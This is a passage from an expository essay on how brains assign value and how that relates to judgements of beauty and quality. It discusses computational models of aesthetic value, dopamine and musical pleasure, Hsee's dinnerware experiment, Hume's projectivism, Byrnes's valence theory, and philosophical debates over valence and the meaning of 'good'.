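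Some tastes seem to carry over between people and between works. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* (2026) reports that visual features predicted how beautiful viewers found two films, *Home* and *Loving Vincent*, from moment to moment. The predictions held for new viewers, whose ratings had not been used to fit the model, and from one film to the other. Predictions for new viewers were less accurate for *Loving Vincent*, an animated film in the style of van Gogh, than for *Home*.

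### From features to liking in the brain

Iigaya and colleagues chose their features by hand, so the brain might use different ones. They therefore took a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects, and trained its last three layers on people's average ratings of the paintings. The network also predicted individual ratings. Its early layers carried information about hue and saturation, while concreteness and movement were easier to decode from the deeper layers, though nobody had trained the network to detect any of these features. Even the layers trained only to recognise objects carried information about how much people liked the paintings.

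Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023) looked for similar steps in the brain in *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*. Six people each rated 1,000 paintings in a scanner over four days. The areas that first process what the eyes see mostly tracked low-level features. Further along the visual pathway, a growing share of the activity tracked high-level features. Parts of the parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex tracked both kinds. In all six people, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose with how much they liked the painting, even when the researchers allowed for signs of attention such as reaction time.

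While people looked at a painting, activity in the parietal and lateral prefrontal areas that tracked its features rose and fell with activity in the medial prefrontal areas that tracked liking. Activity in the visual areas hardly did so. We would expect this if the parietal and lateral prefrontal areas gather the features and the medial prefrontal cortex produces the total value. But these correlations don't show which area influences which.

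Evidence from patients with brain damage is more causal. Avinash Vaidya, Madeleine Sefranek and Lesley Fellows (2018) found that damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which overlaps with the area Iigaya and colleagues linked to liking, changes how much particular attributes count when people judge art. The region therefore seems to help weight attributes. However, value need not be a simple weighted sum. Iigaya and colleagues found that the brain also responds to combinations of high-level features, though adding these combinations to their model only slightly improved its predictions of people's ratings.

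### Ease now and learning for later

The feature account doesn't explain why anyone should enjoy looking at a painting. One common answer is processing fluency, the ease with which a person perceives or understands something. On this view, ease feels good, and people attribute the good feeling to the object. This could explain why people like symmetry and familiar tunes. *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (2017) objects that ease can't explain why people are sometimes drawn to things that are new and hard to process.

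Brielmann and Dayan (2021), in *Introducing a computational model of aesthetic value*, add learning to ease. They assume that an observer carries an internal model of what she is likely to see and hear, and that each experience changes it. An experience is valuable if it is easy to process now, and also if it prepares her for what she expects to meet later. In symbols,

$A = w_r\, r + w_V\, \Delta V$

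where $A$ is aesthetic value, $r$ is the ease of processing the thing now, $\Delta V$ is the improvement in how easily she will process future things, and the two weights say how much each part counts. Ease is the logarithm of the probability that her internal model gives to the thing:

$r = \ln p(s \mid X)$

Here $s$ is the thing and $X$ is the current state of her model. An event she was certain of scores 0, and less expected events score further below 0. Her readiness for the future, $V$, is the average ease of everything she expects to meet, and $\Delta V$ is the change in $V$ that the experience causes.

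Suppose a woman who grew up with Western pop moves to Cairo, where she expects half the songs she hears to be Egyptian. Her internal model still gives pop songs a probability of 0.9 and Egyptian songs 0.1, so a pop song has an ease of −0.11 and an Egyptian song −2.30. If each song she hears moves the model a tenth of the way towards that kind of song, one Egyptian song raises the probability of Egyptian songs to 0.19 and improves her readiness by 0.27. Hearing another pop song instead would worsen her readiness by 0.05.

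If both weights are 1, the pop song is worth −0.15 to her and the Egyptian song −2.03. If learning counts ten times as much as ease, the pop song is worth −0.58 and the Egyptian song 0.38, so she prefers the unfamiliar music. By the time her model gives each kind a probability of 0.5, an Egyptian song is much easier for her to process, but she has nothing useful left to learn from it, and its value falls to −0.74. This account of value can explain why people come to like things as they get used to them and why they get bored.

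Her expectations matter as much as her past. If she were in Cairo for a weekend and expected to go back to hearing nine pop songs out of ten, the first Egyptian song would leave her slightly less prepared. Its value would be −2.61, even with the greater weight on learning.

The formula closely resembles the temporal-difference rule. With both weights set to 1, $A$ is the current reward plus the value of the new state minus the value of the old one, which is a prediction error without discounting. Here, though, the states are those of the woman's own perceptual system, so Brielmann and Dayan have in effect proposed that a brain values its own readiness to perceive.

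Schmidhuber had based a theory of beauty on a similar idea in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). In his theory, an observer finds a thing beautiful when she can describe it briefly in terms she already knows, and interesting while she is still learning to describe it more briefly. He treated beauty and interest as separate, whereas Brielmann and Dayan add ease and learning into one value. If beauty and interest are separate experiences, a single rating of "aesthetic value" may mix the two.

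### Tests of the model

Brielmann and Dayan report that a simple version of their model reproduces existing data on how familiarity, complexity and symmetry affect judgements. Some of the data came from Pablo Tinio and Helmut Leder (2009), who showed people many abstract patterns. People who had seen mostly simple patterns then tended to find complex ones more beautiful, and vice versa. If beauty depended only on how easy a pattern was to process, people would have preferred the kind they had just seen.

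Explaining old data is easier than predicting new ratings. Brielmann, Max Berentelg and Dayan later had 59 people rate 55 computer-blended pictures of dogs, and reported that the model could capture differences between individuals. They represented the pictures by features taken from networks trained to recognise objects, as Iigaya and colleagues had done, so the two approaches can be combined. The features describe what a person perceives, and Brielmann and Dayan's model is a possible explanation of why perceiving it might please them.

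*The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (2023) found that the beauty of the other images in a set affected people's ratings when all the images were alike, but not when they were varied. The model may help to explain this, because if each image changes the viewer's internal model, it should affect her response to a similar image more than to a very different one. The ratings also became less consistent as the set grew. The researchers consider a simpler explanation for that, that people spread their attention more thinly over more images.

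The model may not cover every kind of aesthetic pleasure. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* (2023) points out that people can savour sadness in response to music, or enjoy picturing parts of a novel. A reader can also enjoy a novel because of what happens to the heroine. It isn't obvious how to express any of these pleasures as the probability of something seen or heard.

The model is also flexible, because a researcher who doesn't know what people expect to meet in future, or how heavily they weight learning, can often choose values that fit their ratings. Setting people's expectations in advance would make a better test. An experimenter could tell one group that they will spend the next week sorting pictures of beetles and another that they will sort pictures of shells, then ask both how beautiful they find some unfamiliar beetles. If people value what prepares them for later,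 the first group should find the beetles more beautiful. The experimenter would have to check that this group hadn't rated the beetles higher just because they were resigned to the task.

### When there is nothing to do with the thing

According to the selection account, brains assign value in order to choose what to do next. It's unclear how this explains why people value beauty, because they often can't do anything with what they admire, such as a sunset.

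A defender can reply that the woman in the gallery still has something to select, since she can keep looking or walk on, and her brain has to direct her attention somewhere. *A computational model of aesthetic value* gives everyday examples of choices, such as whether to swipe an image away and where to live. It describes aesthetic value as a signal for maintaining and adapting the perceptual system. On this view, looking is a behaviour like any other, and its benefit is that the viewer will perceive better later.

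But suppose an attendant announces that the gallery is closing. The woman can no longer choose to keep looking, yet the painting doesn't seem any less beautiful to her as she leaves. So her judgement of its beauty can't simply be an estimate of how much staying is worth.

A defender of the selection account could instead say that brains routinely evaluate nearly everything, because there is no way to predict which evaluations will be needed. Lebreton's experiment with pictures fits this reply. But the reply weakens the selection account to the claim that the brain's system for selecting behaviour produces the value of a sunset even when there is no behaviour to select. Experimenters can test this claim by interfering with that system and seeing whether people's enjoyment changes.

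### Dopamine and the pleasure of music

Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) tested whether dopamine affects how much people value music. Twenty-seven people came to the laboratory three times and took a different pill each time. One contained levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, one contained risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, and one was a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. The participants then listened to music, including their own favourites, reported how much pleasure they felt as they listened, and said how much of their own money they would pay for songs.

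Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both the pleasure people reported and their motivation to get the music, and risperidone reduced both. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder*, a review, takes this as evidence that dopamine helps cause musical pleasure. Risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors and makes people drowsy, which might dull any experience, but drowsiness can't explain why levodopa had the opposite effect.

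The result appears to conflict with Berridge's experiments, in which rats with almost no dopamine still seemed to enjoy sugar. Perhaps music differs from sugar because so much of its pleasure lies in waiting for what comes next. The same review describes a study by Valorie Salimpoor and colleagues in which pleasurable music released dopamine in two parts of the striatum, mainly during anticipation in the caudate and mainly during listening in the nucleus accumbens. Or perhaps people who report pleasure are partly reporting how much they want the music to go on. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* (2026) cites recent evidence that opioid receptors, which affect liking in rats, also play a prominent part in people's response to pleasurable music. Ferreri's experiment shows that dopamine affects what people say about their pleasure, but not whether it does so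 through liking or wanting.

Ferreri's experiment also leaves open whether dopamine affects judgements of quality. Someone who took risperidone might enjoy a song less and still think it just as good. The Parkinson's study suggests this could happen, because people with the disease have lost many of their dopamine cells, yet their judgements of paintings were largely preserved. But the comparison is loose, because many patients take levodopa, and rating a painting may depend less on dopamine than being thrilled by music does. A stricter test would repeat Ferreri's experiment and have people rate both how much they are enjoying each song and how good they think it is.

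### The same plates at two prices

Even if a person's tastes stay the same, the value she gives a thing can depend on what she sees beside it. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students to imagine shopping for dinnerware at a clearance sale. One set had 24 intact pieces: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. The larger set had 31 intact pieces, and a buyer could throw the other nine away. Some students saw only one set and others saw both, and all said the most they would pay.

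| | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 9 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Seen side by side | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Students who saw only the smaller set would pay about $9 more than students who saw only the larger one, but those who saw both would pay about $2 more for the larger set. Most of this reversal came from the larger set. Students would pay nearly $9 more for it when they could compare the two, and only $3 less for the smaller set.

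Hsee explains this by how easy each attribute is to evaluate. A shopper who sees one set can't easily tell whether 31 intact pieces is a lot, but she knows that broken saucers are bad. When she sees both sets, she notices at once that the larger one contains everything in the smaller one and more. He found the same pattern with ice cream. People who saw only one serving valued seven ounces overflowing a small cup at $2.26, and eight ounces in a large cup that looked half empty at $1.66. People who saw both servings valued them at $1.56 and $1.85. He expects that people in the ice-cream business would not make this mistake, because they already know what eight ounces is worth.

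These purchases were imaginary, but John List (2002) found a similar reversal with real money at a sports-card show, where people bid more for ten good cards than others did for the same ten plus three poor ones. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023) reports a "mostly successful" replication of Hsee's work.

No single price for each set can produce both rows of the table. Different students saw the sets alone and together, so the result doesn't show that any student contradicted themselves. It also doesn't show that value is arbitrary. The feature account can explain the result if people give little weight to the number of intact pieces when they see one set alone, and much more when they can compare the sets. But the weights then depend on the situation as well as on a person's taste. Assuming a common scale of value doesn't remove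 this dependence, because the same plates get different values on that scale in the two situations.

Defenders of the selection account might say that the joint prices are the correct ones, because 31 good pieces should bring at least as much reward over the years as 24. Hsee thinks that comparing things side by side usually gives a better idea of their objective quality, but that judging them alone often better predicts how much people will enjoy them, because people mostly use things one at a time. In his example, a novelist shows a critic two versions of a book. The critic may prefer one after reading both, even though readers, who will see only one, would have enjoyed the other more.

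Even when only one object is present, people can compare it with things they have seen before. *Beauty in abstract paintings* (2014) reports a contrast effect, in which the paintings people have just looked at change how beautiful the next one seems. So a person judging a single painting may still be comparing it with others, without having chosen which ones.

The woman in the café tasted her two coffees together. If the filter coffee has a subtle flavour that she notices only beside the milky one, she may call the filter coffee better, while two strangers who each drink a different one of the coffees might rate the milky one higher. To test whether learned value explains her judgement, an experimenter would have to measure the learned value and the judgement under the same conditions, either with the cups side by side or one cup at a time.

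## From learned value to the apparent goodness of things

According to the third premise of the selection account, the woman experiences the value her brain assigns to the filter coffee as the coffee being good. A defender of this premise must explain why the goodness seems to be in the coffee and not in her.

### Hume on gilding and staining

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known version of the idea in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He wrote that reason discovers objects as they really are and adds nothing to them, while taste adds to them by "gilding or staining all natural objects with the colours, borrowed from internal sentiment". By taste he meant the capacity to feel approval or disapproval of people's conduct as well as of buildings and poems.

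One of Hume's examples is a circle. He says that Euclid explained all its qualities but never mentioned its beauty, and concludes that the beauty is only an effect the figure has on a mind built to feel it, not something in the circle itself. Similarly, an architect can point to a pillar's base, shaft and cornice but not to its beauty, because the beauty arises only when a suitable spectator looks at the whole.

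This argument is not conclusive. Euclid doesn't mention that wheels roll smoothly either, yet they do so whether or not anyone is looking. Hume could answer that anyone who understands the geometry can work out that a wheel will roll, but someone who had never enjoyed a shape could know all of geometry and still not work out that circles are beautiful.

Hume also anticipates the selection account. In his view, reason only shows people how to get what they want. Taste gives pleasure and pain, and so supplies the first impulse to want anything. For Hume, then, taste both makes the coffee seem good to the woman and moves her to drink it.

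Philosophers often call this view projectivism and support it with a line from Hume's earlier *Treatise* about the mind's tendency to "spread itself on external objects". Millican (2020), in *Hume's Two Enquiries*, warns against treating the two passages alike. In the *Treatise*, Hume is discussing the necessity that people think they find in causes, and he regards the spreading as a mistake, whereas in the later passage he seems to celebrate what taste creates. Millican adds that in Hume's later theory, reason mostly determines what people approve of, because they have to know what an action tends to bring about before they can approve of it.

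Hume never said how people gild objects with their feelings. Boehm (2020), in *Hume's "projectivism" explained*, starts from an objection by the philosopher Barry Stroud. If people gild a painting with their own awe, they should think that the painting feels awe, and nobody thinks that. Perhaps they instead ascribe to it what the awe is a feeling of, namely beauty. But then they can conceive of a painting as having beauty, and it is unclear why it couldn't really have it. Boehm takes Hume to believe that it couldn't.

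Boehm finds a solution in Hume's comparisons between emotions and chemistry. Hume mentions two clear liquids that form a coloured one when mixed. Boehm suggests that a viewer's delight likewise mixes with the sight of the circle and produces something new, the appearance of a beautiful circle. This fits people's experience of beauty, but how the mixing works remains unexplained, and Hume's own examples are mostly of emotions mixing with one another.

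### Valence as a signal that keeps or discards thoughts

Steven Byrnes proposed a mechanism in a series of blog posts in 2023. In the first, *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, he describes two parts of the brain. One produces a thought, which can include what a person is seeing, remembering or planning. The other gives the thought a single number, its valence. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and gets stronger, and if the thought is of doing something now, the person will probably do it. If the valence is negative, the brain discards the thought and picks another, partly at random.

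Suppose it occurs to a man that he could open the window. If the thought has positive valence, he gets up and opens it. If not, he drops the idea and thinks of something else. Byrnes compares this to how some bacteria swim, going straight while things go well and otherwise tumbling and setting off in a random direction. He guesses that the valence signal descends from a similar mechanism in worm-like ancestors 600 million years ago.

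Byrnes uses "valence" to mean motivation, not pleasure. A woman who is cold may find the thought of fetching a sweater motivating without enjoying the walk upstairs, because her thought includes the warmth to come. Someone solving an equation may think of subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help, and drop the idea. That thought had negative valence but wasn't unpleasant. Byrnes attributes pleasure to a different signal, much as Berridge separates liking from wanting.

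Valence in this sense combines reward with learned value. According to Byrnes's second post, *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, innate drives sometimes set valence directly, as when a hungry person starts to eat. Otherwise the brain guesses it from the valence of past thoughts, by a process related to temporal-difference learning. If one thought has often led straight to another, the first thought's valence moves towards the second's. A person can therefore come to value a thing differently just by thinking about it.

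Byrnes says it should seem almost tautological that people do something exactly when the thought of doing it has positive valence. If someone dreads a phone call and makes it anyway, something about it must have motivated her, even if only the idea of getting it over with. As with Hanik's electrified cake, no behaviour could then count against the claim. But Byrnes also claims that a single brain signal provides the motivation in every case, and that claim could turn out to be false.

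### Why the moon seems cool

Whenever Byrnes sees or imagines the moon, it strikes him as cool, so the coolness seems to belong to the moon. He argues that this is an illusion, and that his brain has merely learned to raise the valence of any thought that includes the moon. He can't check whether the moon is cool without thinking of it, which raises the valence. He compares this to the light in a refrigerator, which seems to be always on because it is on whenever anyone opens the door to look.

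This explains why he finds the coolness whenever he looks for it, but not why it seems to belong to the moon rather than to him. Someone with a fear of spiders feels afraid whenever she thinks of one, just as consistently as he finds the moon cool. But she knows that the fear is hers, even while the spider itself seems horrible.

Byrnes also says that people feel their valence because a copy of the signal goes back to the part of the brain that produces thoughts. This copy is one of perhaps hundreds of signals about a person's own state, including hunger and blood pressure. People don't usually mistake hunger for a property of bread, so if they feel valence in a similar way, something else has to explain why they take it for a property of the moon.

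The model does help with a different problem, which is how the woman's opinion of coffee can stay the same when coffee loses its value to her at midnight. Byrnes distinguishes having a valence from imagining one. Someone who imagines being furious may feel only slightly angry. Similarly, the woman could imagine wanting the coffee at breakfast while the thought of drinking it now puts her off. Her opinion might draw on the valence she imagines.

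### One gym, two valences

Because valence belongs to a thought and not to the thing the thought is about, the same thing can have different valences at different moments. Byrnes gives the example of someone with mixed feelings about going to the gym. The idea appeals to her when she thinks of it as keeping her New Year's resolution, and it puts her off when she thinks of the gym as loud and cold. As a simplification, he treats a thought as a set of pieces and its valence as a weighted average of theirs:

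$v = \sum_i a_i v_i$

Here $v_i$ is the valence of piece $i$, and $a_i$ is the share of her attention it gets. The shares add up to 1. Suppose keeping the resolution has a valence of +4 and the cold, loud room has a valence of −3. If she gives 0.6 of her attention to the resolution and 0.4 to the room, the valence of the whole thought is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = +1.2, and she will probably go. If she gives 0.2 to the resolution and 0.8 to the room, the valence is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.6, and she will probably stay at home. The valence changes sign when the resolution gets three-sevenths of her attention, or about 43%.

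The feature account used a similar sum to explain why Mira preferred the harbour scene to the cubist guitarist, but its weights represented her lasting tastes. In Byrnes's sum, the values of the pieces represent a person's tastes, and the weights can change from one second to the next. So the woman can change her mind about going to the gym without learning anything new about it or changing her tastes.

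Switching between the two thoughts may gradually change the values as well. If thinking of the resolution keeps reminding her of the room, the resolution's valence moves towards the room's. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, a single switch lowers it from 4 to 3.3. Switching back makes the room a little less off-putting.

### Liking a concept

People also like or dislike very broad things, such as capitalism or religion. Byrnes argues that liking such a concept is not a meaningful assessment of anything specific. When someone thinks of going to a bar tonight, positive valence amounts to a quick judgement in favour of a specific plan. "Religion" is not a plan or a possible future, and it covers everything from ancient Shinto rituals to a Pope-themed trinket Byrnes bought at the Vatican. Few people who considered all of it carefully would find it all good or all bad.

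Byrnes thinks that someone who likes religion has learned the heuristic that the more a plan or possible future involves religion, the more likely it is to be one she wants. Brains need such heuristics because they constantly have to assess new plans. People whose heuristics conflict can still agree about particular plans. For example, Byrnes likes capitalism and a friend of his dislikes it, yet they tend to agree on specific economic policies, mostly because they disagree about what counts as capitalism.

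This is awkward for an account of quality, because filter coffee isn't a plan either. By the same reasoning, the woman's liking for it is a rule of thumb that helps her choose what to drink. If her verdict expresses only this rule, it is hard to see what she and her friend still disagree about once each has ordered. Byrnes would say that they are arguing over whether the rule is a good one, by reminding each other of cases where it works well or badly. But a rule can work well for one person and badly for another, so both could be right, even though each thinks the other is wrong.

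### Can valences simply add up?

The sum seems to fail when a thought pleases someone because it includes something she dislikes. A woman who hates the gym's music will like the thought that it is about to stop. Including the music should lower the thought's valence, but the more she hates the music, the more the thought pleases her.

Byrnes raises this objection himself. He would reply that "the music that is about to stop" is a separate concept with a positive valence, while the valence of the music alone stays negative. He still thinks valence is roughly additive, but says that concepts can be much subtler than his examples suggest and that he doesn't know the details.

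The reply keeps the sum but makes it harder to test, because if any combination of pieces can count as a new piece with its own value, the model can fit every possible reaction. The reply also doesn't easily explain reactions to new combinations. A woman who hears that the drummer upstairs has sold his drums is pleased at once, though she has had no chance to learn a value for that combination. Perhaps she pictures quiet evenings, which she already values. The values could then still add up, but they would be the values of what she imagines rather than of the drummer and the drums. A researcher could test whether values add up by estimating the value of each piece from a person's reactions to some thoughts, then using those values to predict her reactions to others.

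### What has independent support

Byrnes's series is a theoretical proposal, which he says he has simplified. Strong evidence supports some parts of it, notably learning from prediction errors and the ability of a bodily need to immediately change what an animal pursues. The feature account's success with paintings gives some support to the idea of adding up the values of a thought's pieces, though a feature of a picture is much simpler than a piece of a thought.

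Byrnes's single signal has less support. Carruthers reports that largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence. The positive network links the ventral striatum with parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, while the negative network links the amygdala and anterior insula with other parts of that cortex. Because people can still weigh good against bad, he speaks of a common scale, but he denies that the two form a single dimension with a midpoint. Byrnes could answer that his signal arises later, where the two networks' outputs meet, since he accepts that many brain systems contribute to it. However, the brain scans that support a common scale don't show a signal that keeps some thoughts and discards others.

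Another difficulty is that bad things hold people's attention. Carruthers gives the example of a gruesome accident, which people find hard to look away from. If negative valence discards thoughts, people should stop thinking about the accident. Byrnes explains anxious worries and pain by involuntary attention, which he regards as a separate mechanism, and he could say the same about the accident. But then something other than valence would select people's thoughts in some of the cases that seem worst to them.

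### Command or representation

Byrnes describes what valence does, but philosophers disagree about what it is. They use the word for the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, so their valence is closer to liking than Byrnes's is. Some think this pleasantness or unpleasantness is a command, and others think it represents how good or bad something is.

In *Valence*, Luca Barlassina defends a command theory that he developed with Max Khan Hayward. On this theory, a pleasant experience is one with the content "More of me!" and an unpleasant one is one with the content "Less of me!", where "me" is the experience itself. When a woman enjoys a biscuit, her decision-making system receives a command for more of that experience and works out that another bite will provide it.

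Carruthers's rival view is that valence represents how good or bad something is for the animal, even if the animal has no concept of goodness. He compares valence to the sense of rough number, which lets people and many animals see that one heap has more things than another without counting.

Carruthers's main argument starts from the fact that valence responds to evolved rewards and punishments and whatever predicts them, and so carries information about what is good or bad for the animal. On the theories of mental content he favours, a signal represents something if carrying information about it explains the signal's role. Animals do well by choosing the option with the most positive valence only because valence tracks value. He concludes that valence must represent value, whether or not it is also a command. He then argues that a command would add nothing, because scientists can already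 explain learning and choice in terms of values, likelihoods and effort.

He also argues that a command to get more of an experience amounts to an instruction to act, so it should appear in brain areas that prepare movements or keep goals active. Valence signals instead appear mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex and the structures connected to it. He thinks the accident also counts against the command theory, because "Less of me!" should make people look away.

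Barlassina was responding to Carruthers's earlier work, but his theory suggests answers to both points. On his account, the decision-making system receives the command and then has to turn it into a plan, so there is little reason to look for the command in areas that prepare movements. He also says that most motives to act arise independently of valence, so curiosity could keep people looking at an accident while the experience remains unpleasant.

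The argument from information is harder to answer. One signal can be both information and a command, as a fire alarm is both a sign of smoke and an order to leave. But a defender of the command theory has to find something that the command explains and the information doesn't.

Barlassina's best candidate is people's wish to get rid of an experience. A man who has twisted his ankle wants it to heal and also wants the pain to stop. If the unpleasantness of the pain merely represented the state of his ankle as bad, it could motivate him to protect the ankle but not to end the pain. Someone who has eaten a hot pepper drinks milk to stop the burning even though she knows her mouth is unharmed. If the unpleasantness consisted in representing damage, Barlassina argues, knowing that there was none should have stopped her.

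A representation can persist even when a person believes something that contradicts it. In some visual illusions, two lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and found them equal. But if she had to cut a board to match one of the lines, she would rely on her measurement, whereas the pepper-eater acts on the burning sensation in her mouth.

Carruthers's replies to other cases suggest a better answer. Barlassina imagines a saint who feels proud when a crowd applauds him and is mortified by his own pride. Carruthers says that the saint's brain makes two appraisals, so his achievement seems good to him and his pride in it seems bad. Similarly, he says that the sky and the flowers no longer seem good to a depressed person, and that this lack of joy itself seems bad to them. The burning could likewise seem bad to the pepper-eater, whatever she believes about her mouth. But the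 natural explanation of why the burning seems bad is that it is unpleasant, and unpleasantness is what the theory was meant to explain.

Barlassina also describes two doctors looking at a terrible neck injury. Both see that it is bad, but one is horrified and the other, a sadist, enjoys the sight. Barlassina concludes that representing the injury as bad can't be what makes the sight unpleasant. Discussing a similar case, Carruthers replies that judging a thing bad, which takes concepts, differs from the more basic way valence makes it seem bad. Applied to the sadist, this reply implies that he judges the injury bad while his valence represents it as good. This protects Carruthers's theory but is a problem for the selection account, because the sadist's verdict doesn't match his valuation.

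The command theory also has weaknesses. Rats with damage to part of the amygdala still react to salt as if it tasted pleasant, but they refuse all but very weak salt solutions. Barlassina cites these rats as evidence against a simpler theory, that pleasure is a command to get more of the food. On his own theory, the rats want more of the pleasant experience, but the damage stops this from affecting what they drink. But if a command can have no effect on behaviour, it is hard to show from behaviour that the command exists. Barlassina also admits that he doesn't know why such commands evolved, since animals could have had urges to eat and drink without them. Carruthers can at least say that valence helps animals compare their options.

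### Whether valence can be mistaken

The dispute matters because a representation, unlike a command, can be mistaken. "Shut the door" may be foolish to say, and people may ignore it, but it is neither true nor false.

Carruthers describes someone who eats a chicken salad, wakes up vomiting, and for weeks can't bear the thought of chicken. Suppose the salad was fine and a virus made her ill. If valence represents value, her disgust misrepresents chicken as bad for her, but if valence is only a command for less of the experience, her disgust isn't an error, though she may miss some good meals because of it.

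Her case also supports the third premise. A night of illness changed what her brain had learned about chicken, and afterwards chicken seemed disgusting to her, though the food itself had not changed. So a change in learned value can apparently change how good a thing seems, perhaps indirectly, by changing how much a person enjoys it.

But not every value a brain assigns is an experience. Carruthers imagines someone proofreading a dull article who reads the word "island" and suddenly starts thinking of a Caribbean holiday. In his explanation, the word unconsciously activated the memory, and the memory's positive valence then drew her attention to it. If so, valence was affecting her thoughts before she felt anything. The third premise can therefore hold only for some of the values brains assign.

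For those values, the representation theory gives the better answer to Stroud's question about what people ascribe to a painting or a cup of coffee. The woman in the café ascribes to the coffee the goodness that her feeling represents, not the feeling itself. A command for more of an experience isn't about the coffee, so Barlassina would have to add a step from "more of this experience" to "this is good coffee". But Hume could hardly accept the representation theory's answer. Coffee can be good for someone before she tastes it, and if valence represents that goodness, then taste sometimes discovers value instead of adding it.

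Carruthers means adaptive value, which depends on what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. This is different from quality. The pleasant taste of saccharin is a mistake by the standard of adaptive value, but water sweetened with it could still be an excellent drink for someone who wants something sweet without the calories. A listener whose valence never misrepresented adaptive value might still be wrong about which of two fugues is better.

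## Judging something good without wanting it, and judging it correctly

According to the sufficiency premise, people build their considered judgements of quality from learned values alone. But people often call a thing good without wanting it. They can also apparently be wrong about whether it is good, which is puzzling if their judgement only expresses what their brain has learned to value.

### Verdicts that leave people unmoved

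People can judge something good without wanting or enjoying it, and can want something they judge bad. A wine judge who has given up alcohol can sip, spit and award a gold medal to a wine she has no wish to drink. A critic can enjoy none of a three-hour film about a famine and still name it the best film of the year. A man can play the same pop song every morning and admit that it's a bad song.

In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), the philosopher Michael Stocker argued that illness, exhaustion or despair can take away a person's desire for something without changing her belief that it is good. For example, a depressed woman may see that it would be good to visit her lonely neighbour but have no desire to get out of bed. Stocker's argument contradicted many philosophers' assumption that people are attracted to whatever they believe is good.

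Of the four cases, the critic is the easiest for the selection account to explain. She didn't enjoy the film, but she may want to see it again and make her friends see it, and learned value has more to do with wanting than with enjoyment. The man with the song wants it and enjoys it, so his verdict conflicts with both. The wine judge and the depressed woman think something is good but don't want it at all.

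Their verdicts look more like beliefs than desires. As Brokensha (2019) explains in *Beliefs, Desires, & Hybrids*, the two are usually distinguished by how they relate to the world. A belief can be true or false and should change to fit the world, but a desire is neither true nor false and moves people to make the world fit it. Brokensha argues that we should presume moral judgements can be of either kind until someone gives a good reason to think otherwise. If the same goes for judgements of quality, the sufficiency premise may be true of some and false of others. Someone who says "this is good" while eating may be expressing a desire, whereas the wine judge reports a belief.

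### Good knives and good cars

Peter Geach explained in *Good and Evil* (1956) how such a belief could be about something definite. Suppose a man sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. But they could not learn that it is a good car by one of them noticing that it is good and the other that it is a car. Geach concluded that "good" works with a noun, and that the standard depends on the noun. A good knife cuts well and stays sharp, but the same object may make a terrible screwdriver.

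Anyone who knows what knives are for can therefore recognise a good one without wanting to cut anything. This account seems to fit the wine judge, who knows the standard for a Rioja and can tell that this one meets it.

All of this is consistent with the selection account. Knives have to be sharp because people want to cut things, so the standard comes from what people value. Checking a knife against it is just measurement. But the standard need not come from what the person applying it values.

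Geach's point helps less when the noun doesn't supply a standard. Knowing what a fugue is doesn't settle whether a strict one is better than a surprising one, so two critics may disagree about this even if both understand the word.

### Guiding choices

R. M. Hare thought that an account like Geach's leaves out what people use the word "good" for. In *The Language of Morals* (1952) he argued that they use it to commend things, and commend things to guide choices. He distinguished this commending meaning from the criteria for applying the word, which differ between knives and wines and between societies.

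Hare imagined a missionary who arrives among cannibals with a phrasebook that correctly translates their word for "good". The cannibals apply it to people who are bold and collect a lot of scalps, while the missionary applies it to people who are meek. They disagree, because each commends a kind of person the other would not. If "good" meant only the criteria each side uses for it, they would be talking about different things and have nothing to disagree about. The woman in the café and her friend could disagree about coffee in the same way, even if she judges it by clarity and he judges it by sweetness.

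This is close to the selection account, since it ties the meaning of "good" to choosing. Hare also anticipated the case of the wine judge. A verdict may guide other people's choices or future ones, and he thought people have standards only for things that somebody might conceivably have to choose between.

Geach replied that calling something a good knife influences only people who want a knife. Such people normally want a good one, so the word often guides choices, but he thought this followed from its meaning and was not the meaning itself. The case of the depressed woman makes his reply attractive, because she isn't advising anyone to visit the neighbour, and her belief that a visit would be good doesn't guide her own choice. Hare could say that she uses "good" to mean what other people would commend, or what she once would have commended. But she might insist that she means exactly what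 she meant before she fell ill.

Geach and Hare disagreed about what "good" means, whereas the selection account is about what produces the judgement that something is good. Even if Geach was right about the word, the judgement could still come from valuation, provided that someone can identify which valuation.

### Whose valuation, and when

One possibility is that the judgement draws on earlier choices. The wine judge drank for twenty years before she stopped, and the depressed woman used to visit her neighbour gladly. Their brains may have kept what they learned, as a stored verdict or as weights on features, even though it no longer motivates them to act.

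Evidence from brain damage fits this idea. Elliot, the patient who could no longer assign different values to different options, did well when Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio (1991) tested his moral reasoning and his understanding of the consequences of actions. He said that after all that, he still wouldn't know what to do. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Unlike Elliot, they reasoned about moral problems at a level more typical of children. Perhaps Elliot relied on three decades of normal valuation before his brain tumour, which the other two never had. But they are only two people, early brain damage can disturb many kinds of learning, and the researchers did not test how they judged the quality of things such as wine or films.

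Stored verdicts can't explain judgements of new things. Suppose the depressed woman reads a poem published last week and thinks it's good, but doesn't want to read another line. Her brain could have worked out the poem's value from its features without that value motivating her, perhaps because everything now seems to take too much effort. Michael Treadway and colleagues (2012) found that people with depression were less willing than others to work for rewards and took less account of how large or likely a reward was. This suggests that depression can affect valuation itself, not just the willingness to make an effort.

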